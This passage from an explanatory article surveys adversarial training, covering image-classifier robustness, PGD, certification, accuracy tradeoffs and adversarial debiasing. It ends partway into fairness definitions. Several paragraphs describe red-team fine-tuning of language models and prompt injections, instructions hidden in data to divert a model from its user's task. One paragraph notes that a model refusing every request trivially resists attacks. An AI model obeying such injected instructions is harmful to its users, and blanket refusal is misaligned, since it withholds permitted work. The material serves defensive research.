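# Adversarial training in robustness, fairness and alignment research: four methods under one name

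## What "adversarial training" means and how its uses differ

In machine learning, adversarial training means training a model against an opponent that tries to defeat it. The opponent may be a search procedure that looks for inputs the model gets wrong, or a second model with its own objective. The name covers at least four procedures. In one, an image classifier learns from pictures that a search procedure has altered to mislead it. In another, a predictor is trained so that a second network cannot work out a person's sex or race from its outputs. In a third, developers fine-tune (further train) a language model on attacks that testers or other models have found. In a fourth, called latent adversarial training, the opponent changes the numbers the model computes internally while the model learns to behave well despite the changes.

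These procedures look alike and draw on a few of the same articles from 2013 and 2014, but evidence that one works is not evidence about the others. For example, a lender's model could withstand every small change to its inputs and still treat applicants differently by race.

### The shared form

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, written θ. It takes an input x, such as an image, a row of census data or a prompt, and returns an output. A loss L measures how far that output is from y, the output the developer wanted. For a classifier, the loss is close to zero if nearly all the probability falls on the right label, and large if it falls on a wrong one. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer finds the direction of change in θ that would raise the loss fastest and moves θ slightly in the opposite direction. Ordinary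 training repeats this on batches of examples until the average loss stops falling.

Adversarial training adds a second player. For the current θ, the adversary picks something, a, from a set A of permitted choices so as to push the loss as high as it can, and the model has to do well against that pick:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a \in A}\ L(\theta, a)$$

The inner part of the expression finds the adversary's best choice for a given θ, and the outer part looks for the θ at which that choice does the least harm. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative networks, calls this kind of contest a zero-sum game, meaning that the players' losses always add up to zero.

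*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an exact solution for logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results into a score. If the adversary may change each pixel by at most ε, its perturbation budget, its best move is to shift every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction hurts the correct class. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For an image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the score falls by 3.92. That is enough to reduce a classifier's confidence from 98% to 50%, though no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range.

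No such formula exists for deep networks. The loss surface has many separate peaks and valleys for both players, so gradient methods can stop short of the best point. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence fail for generative networks, and that the practical methods in use do not solve the game exactly. In practice, the adversary takes a few steps, then the model takes one, and the cycle repeats. An adversary that searches badly finds a maximum that is too low, so the training loss alone does not distinguish a robust model from a weak adversary.

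What the adversary chooses depends on the method:

- In training a classifier on worst-case inputs, it chooses a small change to the pixels of each image.
- In removing a protected attribute (a trait such as sex or race that a decision should not depend on), it chooses the weights of a second classifier, which tries to predict that attribute from the model's output or internal features.
- In red-team fine-tuning, it chooses a prompt, or a passage of text to hide in a document the model will read.
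- In latent adversarial training, it chooses a vector to add to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

The place of the maximum in the formula matters as well. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote training on worst-case inputs as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

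where δ is the change to the input, S is the set of allowed changes and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The maximum sits inside the average, so the adversary solves a fresh problem for every image and carries nothing over to the next. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, put it outside:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ D(\theta, \phi)$$

Here φ stands for the weights of the second network, and D is an average over the whole population that rises as that network gets better at predicting the sensitive variable. The same φ applies to everyone, so the maximum outside the average concerns a statistical pattern across people, whereas the maximum inside the average concerns what could happen to each individual input.

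Edwards and Storkey also point out that their formula, taken alone, has a useless solution in which the model maps every input to the same representation, so the adversary can learn nothing from it. They add terms that reward useful representations. Language models can have the same problem, since a model that refuses every request resists every attack.

Red-team fine-tuning often departs from the form altogether. A developer who trains on a fixed attack set collects attacks a₁ to aₙ beforehand, decides how the model should have responded to each, and minimizes the ordinary average loss over the list:

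$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, a_i)$$

Training a model to refuse a fixed list of prompts has no inner maximization. If the model learns to refuse those prompts by their wording, the procedure does not search for rewordings the model would fail to refuse. Training against an attacker that keeps producing new attacks on the current model restores the maximization, at least approximately.

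Debiasing departs less from the min-max form. The second network minimizes its own loss, and *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) adds a correction to the predictor's step that the plain form does not contain. Latent adversarial training keeps the form and only moves δ from the input to a hidden layer.

### How one name came to cover two ideas

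Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one set, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The researchers named such inputs adversarial examples and found that networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of them.

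They also tried feeding the adversarial examples back into training. They kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and brought the error on ordinary handwritten digits below 1.2%, against about 1.3% for dropout, a standard way of preventing overfitting. The benefit they reported was therefore better generalization rather than security. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the input, so perturbing hidden layers is as old as adversarial training itself. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most.

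A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a way to make adversarial examples with a single gradient computation. They used "adversarial training" to mean mixing these examples into the training data and regenerating them against the current model throughout training. This cut the error on digits altered by the one-step method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another, so the gain came from the search for bad cases. They noted that the procedure could be seen as learning to play an adversarial game. Mądry and colleagues later made the game explicit and tied it to robust optimization, which minimizes the worst loss over a specified set of changes and which they trace back to Wald.

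The other idea, networks that compete, has a separate history. Edwards and Storkey trace it to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a network learned a code whose parts an adversary could not predict from one another. It became famous with Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who trained a generator G to turn random noise z into samples such as images, and a discriminator D to estimate the probability that a sample was real:

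$$\min_{G}\ \max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

"Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator, which it calls the adversary, to the police. With unlimited capacity, the game has one solution, in which the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator gives every sample a one-half probability of being real. Early in training, however, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently that the generator gets almost no gradient, so the paper suggests training the generator on a different objective with the same fixed point. With that change, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

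Researchers in domain adaptation adopted competing networks almost at once. They train a model on labelled data of one kind, such as film reviews, and then apply it to unlabelled data of another kind. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained features that help to predict the label, while a domain classifier tries to tell from those features which kind of data an input came from. The method uses a layer from the earlier *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, so that training pushes the features in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse. Ganin and colleagues derived the method from a bound on the error in the new domain, and cited generative adversarial networks as a related idea with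 a very different goal.

Edwards and Storkey took inspiration from this work and replaced the domain with a sensitive variable such as gender. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues used the heading "Adversarial training" for a paragraph on earlier work that discussed generative networks and their use for fairness. The paragraph did not mention adversarial examples, which a security researcher would have expected under that heading.

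Some of the overlap came from shared authorship. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples and both 2014 papers, and slides by Goodfellow (2017) grouped board games, generative networks and spam filters facing spammers as adversarial situations in machine learning. Burst (2019), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the term in language processing, warned readers not to confuse the two methods, which are independent. Burst's labels for them, training with adversarial examples and "min-max optimization", are less helpful, because Mądry and colleagues had already written the former as a min-max problem. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) distinguishes them better, by what the maximization ranges over, which is input samples in one case and a discriminator's parameters in the other.

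Researchers later applied both ideas to language models. Words are discrete, so it isn't obvious what would count as a tiny change to one. The researchers in Burst's survey got around this in two ways. Some perturbed the vectors that represent words inside the network. Others visibly altered the text, for instance by adding irrelevant sentences to a reading test, and trained on the results.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a procedure that combines the two lineages. OpenAI trained an attacking model and a group of defending models at the same time, as in the competing-networks design, and the attacker produced worst-case inputs. These were chiefly prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in data that a model reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. Once the attacker was trained, OpenAI kept it fixed and used it to generate attacks for training a further model, GPT-5.6,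 and called that adversarial training as well.

### Adversary, attacker and threat model

Papers often use "adversary" for two things. Strictly, an adversary is the search procedure or second model that works against the model during training, while an attacker is a real or simulated opponent who acts on the finished model. Only the adversary is restricted to the set A that the developer specified.

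A threat model states what an attacker can change, what it knows, what resources it can use, and what counts as its success. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by similar criteria and also by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where it can see everything about the model and its defences, to black-box, where it can at most send queries and read the answers.

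Carlini and colleagues want researchers to state a threat model even when they have no security motive, because without one nobody can say what result would refute a claim of robustness. The threat model also limits what critics can count as a refutation. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may show that the defence is of little use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

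### Five questions to ask of any method

1. What does the adversary control? Training gives no direct protection against changes outside that set. Carlini and colleagues say plainly that robustness to changes of bounded size does not imply robustness in more realistic settings, though they think a model that lacks the former will almost certainly lack the latter.

2. What earns the adversary a reward? It may gain from any rise in the loss, or only from one particular output. OpenAI's attacker earned its reward for a valid failure such as a successful injection, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting and also completing the original task, which removes the easy option of doing nothing. An adversary in debiasing gains by guessing the protected attribute correctly and has no interest in whether the model's predictions are accurate.

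3. Does the adversary change as the model changes? The examples of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did, since they remade them against the current model throughout. A fixed attack set does not. GPT-Red did while it was training against its defenders and then stopped, and OpenAI's account leaves open how closely the attacks it later wrote followed GPT-5.6 as that model improved.

4. Whom does the adversary stand for? Sometimes it stands for a criminal or a prankster. It can also stand for bad luck: Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, whereas a deliberate search may find it. Edwards and Storkey used one method for two purposes with different answers. When they removed names from photographs, the adversary stood for a stranger who might read them. When they made a classifier fair,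 nobody was trying to guess anyone's gender, and the adversary served as a measuring instrument for how much the representation still depended on it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state outright that the threat they have in mind is *not* an attacker with access to the model's activations. Their adversary stands in for failures that nobody has yet found.

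5. What follows if training succeeds? For Mądry and colleagues, if the loss is small at every allowed change, no attack within the set can fool the network, whoever launches it. The "if" carries a good deal, because a search finds the maximum and a search can miss. A certified guarantee, meaning a proof that no change within a stated set alters the output for a given input, takes more than this. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the best possible adversary, seeing only the predictions, can do no better than guess from base rates, the predictions are statistically independent of the protected attribute. Their argument that training ends at such a point assumes that it converges and that the adversary's loss has a convenient shape, and they concede that most neural networks do not meet their assumptions. Low loss on a fixed attack set establishes good behaviour on those attacks, and anything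 further is a bet that new attacks will resemble them. Latent adversarial training makes a bet of another kind, that a model able to cope with disturbed activations will also cope with inputs no one has tried, and support for that has to come from tests on failures held out of training.

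## Training a classifier to withstand small input changes

Researchers have measured training on worst-case inputs for longer than any of the other three methods. Most of the measurements come from small image collections, such as MNIST, which contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse and truck. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that still classified 45.8% of test images correctly under their hardest attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training classified 3.5% correctly under the same attack.

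### The procedure

The developer first chooses a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change, and a budget ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, can move by at most 8. Training then repeats these steps for every batch of images:

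1. Start each image from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute how the loss responds to each pixel value, and move every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

Steps 2 to 4 are projected gradient descent, or PGD. With α as the step size and Π as the operation that pulls a point back into the allowed set S around the image x, one step is

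$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10 and forty steps of size 0.01 for MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1 and they set ε at 0.3. They used one random start each time an image came up in training, because the image would get a new start the next time. Each PGD step requires its own gradient computation, which makes the method compute-intensive. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute needed for training with a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training.

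### One norm and one budget

A linear classifier with three inputs shows how much the choice of norm matters. It predicts +1 when the score w·x is positive, where w = (2, −1, 1). The input x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) has true label +1 and a score of 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9. This is also the margin, the amount the score can fall before the prediction flips.

Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by up to ε. It does the most damage by lowering the first and third coordinates and raising the second, which reduces the margin by 2ε + ε + ε. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.9 − 4ε. This is 0.5 when ε is 0.1, but −0.1 when ε is 0.25, so the classifier misclassifies the input at the larger ε.

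If the Euclidean length of the change can be at most 0.25, the adversary does best by moving the input directly against w, whose length is √6, or about 2.45. The margin then falls by about 0.61, to about 0.29. If the same limit applies to the L1 norm instead, the adversary puts the whole change into the first coordinate, where the weight is largest.

| Norm | Best use of a budget of 0.25 | Margin left | Budget at which the label flips |
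|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Move all three coordinates by 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.225 |
| L2 | Move directly against w | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| L1 | Move only the first coordinate | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A claim that this classifier is "robust at 0.25" is thus true in two norms and false in the third. The differences between norms are larger for images, which have more coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, well over the L2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly use. But that L2 budget allows a single value to move by half its range, which the L∞ budget forbids, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

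The norm also affects how many features the model learns to rely on. An L∞ adversary lowers the margin in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, so training favors using a few strong features and dropping the weak ones. An L1 adversary lowers it in proportion to the largest absolute weight, so training favors spreading reliance over many features.

### Why the gradient at the worst input serves for the weight update

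Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights may change which alteration is worst. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s. If the loss is smooth and there is exactly one worst change δ*, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at δ*:

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

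The linear example is consistent with this. Its worst margin is w·x minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 0.1, the gradient of this margin with respect to w is (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which equals the altered input.

Training deep networks with PGD doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the networks' activation functions have kinks and PGD may find a local maximum of the loss rather than the global one. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink, and that a local maximum is still the worst point in some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an adversary confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

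Even a search that always found the worst input would not guarantee that each training step lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any worst input lowers this loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which several changes tie for worst and the step raises the loss, however small the learning rate.

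Suppose a model has two weights, and two input changes, A and B, are equally damaging. The gradient of the loss is (1, 1) under A and (−2, 1) under B. Stepping against A's gradient decreases both weights equally. For each unit of decrease, the loss under A falls by 2 but the loss under B rises by 1, so the worst-case loss rises. Decreasing only the second weight would lower both losses.

Latorre and colleagues look for such a step by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with their method gained robustness faster early in training than networks trained with PGD. Plain PGD did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, both very common, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts their method to language.

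In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that training a linear classifier can fail to converge when the attacker and the classifier alternate best responses. This can happen even though the game they studied has a unique pure equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust. The case for step 5 is therefore mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and that the trained networks also resisted several attacks not used in training.

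### When the search falls short

Running a stronger attack on a trained model shows how many errors a weaker attack missed. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 56.1% accurate against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when they gave the attack more steps and twenty random starts.

Training with too weak a search can leave a network with no robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 design on examples from the one-step method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The network correctly classified 95.1% of one-step attacks and 90.3% of unaltered images, but 0.0% of PGD attacks. The one-step method produces such a narrow range of alterations that the network can learn to recognize them and infer the label from them. Researchers now call a sudden collapse of this kind catastrophic overfitting.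 At small budgets, though, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so one step finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

One-step tests can also make a weak defence look strong. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7. When pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could really have been that accurate.

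Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD is a strong enough attack by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several images. The searches ended at peaks in the loss that were far apart but very similar in height, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could exist, and the experiment cannot rule out that some networks have uninformative gradients. Researchers now typically test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, because many defences that passed weaker tests later failed stronger ones.

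Accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 64.2% when Mądry and colleagues built their attacks on a separately trained copy of it, and 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training. These are black-box results, so they don't measure worst-case robustness.

### Empirical robustness and certified guarantees

All the accuracies above are empirical, meaning that they count the images that survived the particular attacks that were run. A certified guarantee is proved without running an attack. The formula for the linear classifier gives one, because 0.9 − 4ε is positive for every ε below 0.225, so no attack in that range can succeed. Deep networks have no such formula, but other methods can give a bound that is guaranteed to hold.

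Interval bounds are lower and upper limits on the value that each unit in the network could take. At ε = 0.1, the inputs of the linear example lie between 0.3 and 0.5, between 0 and 0.2, and between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the exact answer. With more layers the bound becomes loose, because the calculation treats units as independent even when they depend on the same inputs. For example, if two units both equal x, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic lets each unit vary separately by ε, so the calculated difference can vary by 2ε. Developers can train a network directly on the bound, which tightens it but restricts what the network can learn.

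Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier built around the network. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and takes a vote among the network's answers. Shifting the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only by a limited amount. If the winning class has probability at least p, with p above one half, then no change with a Euclidean length below

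$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. A computer has to estimate p by sampling, often with thousands of runs of the network per image, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. More noise can certify larger changes, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

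Like PGD training, both kinds of certificate apply to a stated norm and budget, and neither proves that the classifier's original answer was correct. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, judged the provable bounds of the time to be much weaker than the robustness that adversarial training attained in tests. True robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack, because a proof may not cover every input on which the classifier is robust, and an attack may not find every change that causes an error.

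RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this kind of work, accepts models with certificates but mainly ranks models by empirical robustness. A high rank is evidence that a model resists four strong attacks, but it does not prove that other attacks would fail.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and that of a smaller version fell from 92.7% to 79.4%. Some features help on average, but the adversary can reverse them, so the model has to stop using them. The boundary between classes also becomes more complicated, because it has to go around a region for each image rather than a point. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks put every digit in the same class, though ordinary training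 of the same networks worked.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this effect for 186 models listed on RobustBench. The comparison below is with ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related architecture. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean accuracy on clean images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean change from ordinary training |
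|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one instead. Leaving those models out changes the CIFAR-100 gap to 14.0 points and the other gaps by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best result in each track was at most 0.4 points above its ordinary counterpart.

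The averages include old and weak models, so the most robust model better indicates what is possible. In Bunzel's data, that model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is MeanSparse, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, 5.9 points higher, so MeanSparse makes about thirteen times as many errors on them. Averages also do not show which classes lose the most accuracy.

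Developers can partly control the tradeoff between robustness and clean accuracy. A widely used variant called TRADES trains on the ordinary loss plus β times a measure of how far the adversary can move the prediction. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Another approach, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. It has the smallest clean-accuracy gap to the best ordinary model on the main CIFAR-10 track, at 4.3 points, though users who face no attacker have little reason to accept even that loss.

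### Overfitting, data and scale

Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. One symptom of a shortage is robust overfitting, in which the model keeps improving against attacks on its training images while its accuracy against attacks on new images peaks and then falls. Accuracy on unaltered images may still be rising, so a developer who watches only that will miss the decline. The simplest remedy is to set some images aside, attack them at intervals during training and save the version of the model that classifies them most accurately under attack.

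In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) list robust overfitting among the method's pathologies and look for a cause in the loss. An attacker wants a wrong label, but the training adversary maximizes a smooth surrogate for error, which can lead it to choose different input changes. Tramèr and Boneh found a related gap between training and test accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 models trained on two attacks at once had 100% accuracy on the training set, but on test images, the better of the models trained on L∞ and L1 attacks had 61.1% accuracy against whichever attack was more effective.

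In *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) proved for a linear classifier that adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when there are few training examples, though it helps when there are many. They found the same effect on standard image datasets when the changes were visible and removed information about the class, such as by covering part of the object.

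The obvious response is more data, and generative models can supply it. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the resulting loss with a formula of the kind used for language models:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. They let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Their best model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, thousands of times as many as CIFAR-10 contains, and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record. Bunzel's 2026 leader scores just over a point higher.

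The fitted formula predicts slow gains and then a plateau near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This estimate extrapolates far beyond runs of around 10²¹ operations, and better algorithms would change it.

They explain the plateau with a small study in which people also agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked images. The attack had altered some pictures so much that they no longer looked like what the label said. Changes of up to 8/255 are therefore already large enough to change the correct answer for some images, and a model that scored 100% would be wrong about those images.

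The amount of data used in ordinary training is a poor predictor of a classifier's robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, under attacks that include random perturbations and geometric masks. The masks' average success rates were between 8.1% and 39.7% against four models trained on 142 million images, and between 20.5% and 55.5% against five models trained on about 22 billion. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data.

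### Other norms and held-out attacks

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 models on one type of change and tested them on others to see how far robustness transfers. A model trained on L∞ changes of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy against them. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an L∞ and an L1 change for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an L∞ change and a small rotation and shift. A model trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy against L∞ changes. Robustness transferred better from L1 to L∞ changes than the other way, and a model trained on L1 changes had 53.4% accuracy against L∞ ones.

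Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some data the conflict is unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature usually gives the right label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. A tiny change to every feature can reverse all the weak ones, so a classifier that resists L∞ changes must rely on the strong one. An L1 adversary can instead concentrate its whole allowed change on the strong feature and reverse it, so resisting that attack requires relying on the weak features. No classifier for this data can have an average error below one half across the two attacks. Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that photographs work this way, but the norms create the same conflict in the linear example.

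On MNIST, a network can learn a defense that relies on the norm used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust digit classifier used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which ignored pixels below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and an L∞ adversary cannot push them past the threshold, but an L2 adversary can by concentrating its budget on a few pixels.

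The network had nevertheless seemed to resist large L2 changes when Mądry and colleagues tested it with PGD. Tramèr and Boneh explain that the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD can't detect that a larger change would work. Robustness had appeared to transfer from L∞ to L2 only because PGD failed to find the changes that fool the network. When they also used attacks that don't need gradients, their own L∞-trained model had an accuracy of 11.3% at an L2 budget of 2.

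Training on several attacks together helps, but accuracy falls short of what models trained on one attack each suggest is possible. Tramèr and Boneh's best model for L∞ and L1 changes had 61.1% accuracy against the worse of the two, compared with a suggested upper limit of 66.2%. The compute needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks. This training leaves out combinations of attacks, and a model with 65.7% accuracy against either L∞ changes or rotations dropped to 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both.

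These tests still use only a few familiar kinds of change. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models and tested them on attacks such as simulated fog and snow, optimized to cause errors. For each attack, their score compares a model with one trained directly on that attack, which would get about 100. They then average the scores over six attacks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an undefended network scored 14.0. L∞ training raised the score to 42.3 at a budget of 4/255, but larger budgets lowered it, to 31.8 at 32/255. The score against L∞ attacks themselves rose from 72.1 to 88.1 over the same range, so a developer who tested only with those attacks would have picked one of the models that generalized worse.

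L2 training did better, with a best score of 50.7. Adding L∞ training doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), a later rewrite of the same paper, uses a harder benchmark on full ImageNet. The core of the benchmark is eight attacks that defenders may not train on, including wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons, pixelation and elastic warping. The attacker has full access to the model and runs PGD on the settings of each effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. The score is plain accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks.

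| Model | Clean images | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Eight held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |

The three ResNet-50 rows show that adversarial training gives some protection against held-out attacks, but not much. It lowered clean accuracy by at least 20 points, and the network still misclassified at least six of every seven attacked images. Accuracy also varied widely by attack. The L∞-trained network got 23.9% against wood grain and 0.7% against the polygons. A larger, more modern network with no adversarial training did better on the held-out attacks than either robust ResNet-50, though it failed completely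 against L∞ changes. L∞ accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose between models of different designs when future attacks are unknown.

Some additions to the training help. Kaufmann and colleagues combined L∞ training at 4/255 with PixMix, a technique that blends other pictures into the training images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, this raised the held-out score from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy by two points. Limiting the adversary by an estimate of what people can perceive, instead of a norm, raised the score on a 100-class ImageNet subset from 22.6% to 26.2%, and penalizing variation in the network's high-level features raised it to 29.5%. Casper and colleagues addressed the same problem by perturbing the hidden layers.

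## Removing a protected attribute from predictions or representations

Adversarial debiasing leaves the model's inputs unaltered. A bank's model for scoring loan applications, for example, receives each form as the applicant filled it in, but it may treat men and women differently. Deleting the question about sex isn't enough to prevent this, because occupation, marital status and working hours can together reveal the answer. The developer therefore trains a second network, the adversary, to guess the protected attribute (here, sex) from the model's predictions or internal features, and trains the model to make those guesses fail. The adversary represents an auditor who checks the decisions for traces of sex, or a later user who builds something new on the model's internal features.

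### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Let Z be the protected attribute, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction, each either 0 or 1. Demographic parity requires both groups to receive the positive prediction at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1)$$

Equalized odds compares only people who have the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, Z=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, Z=1) \quad \text{for } y = 0, 1$$

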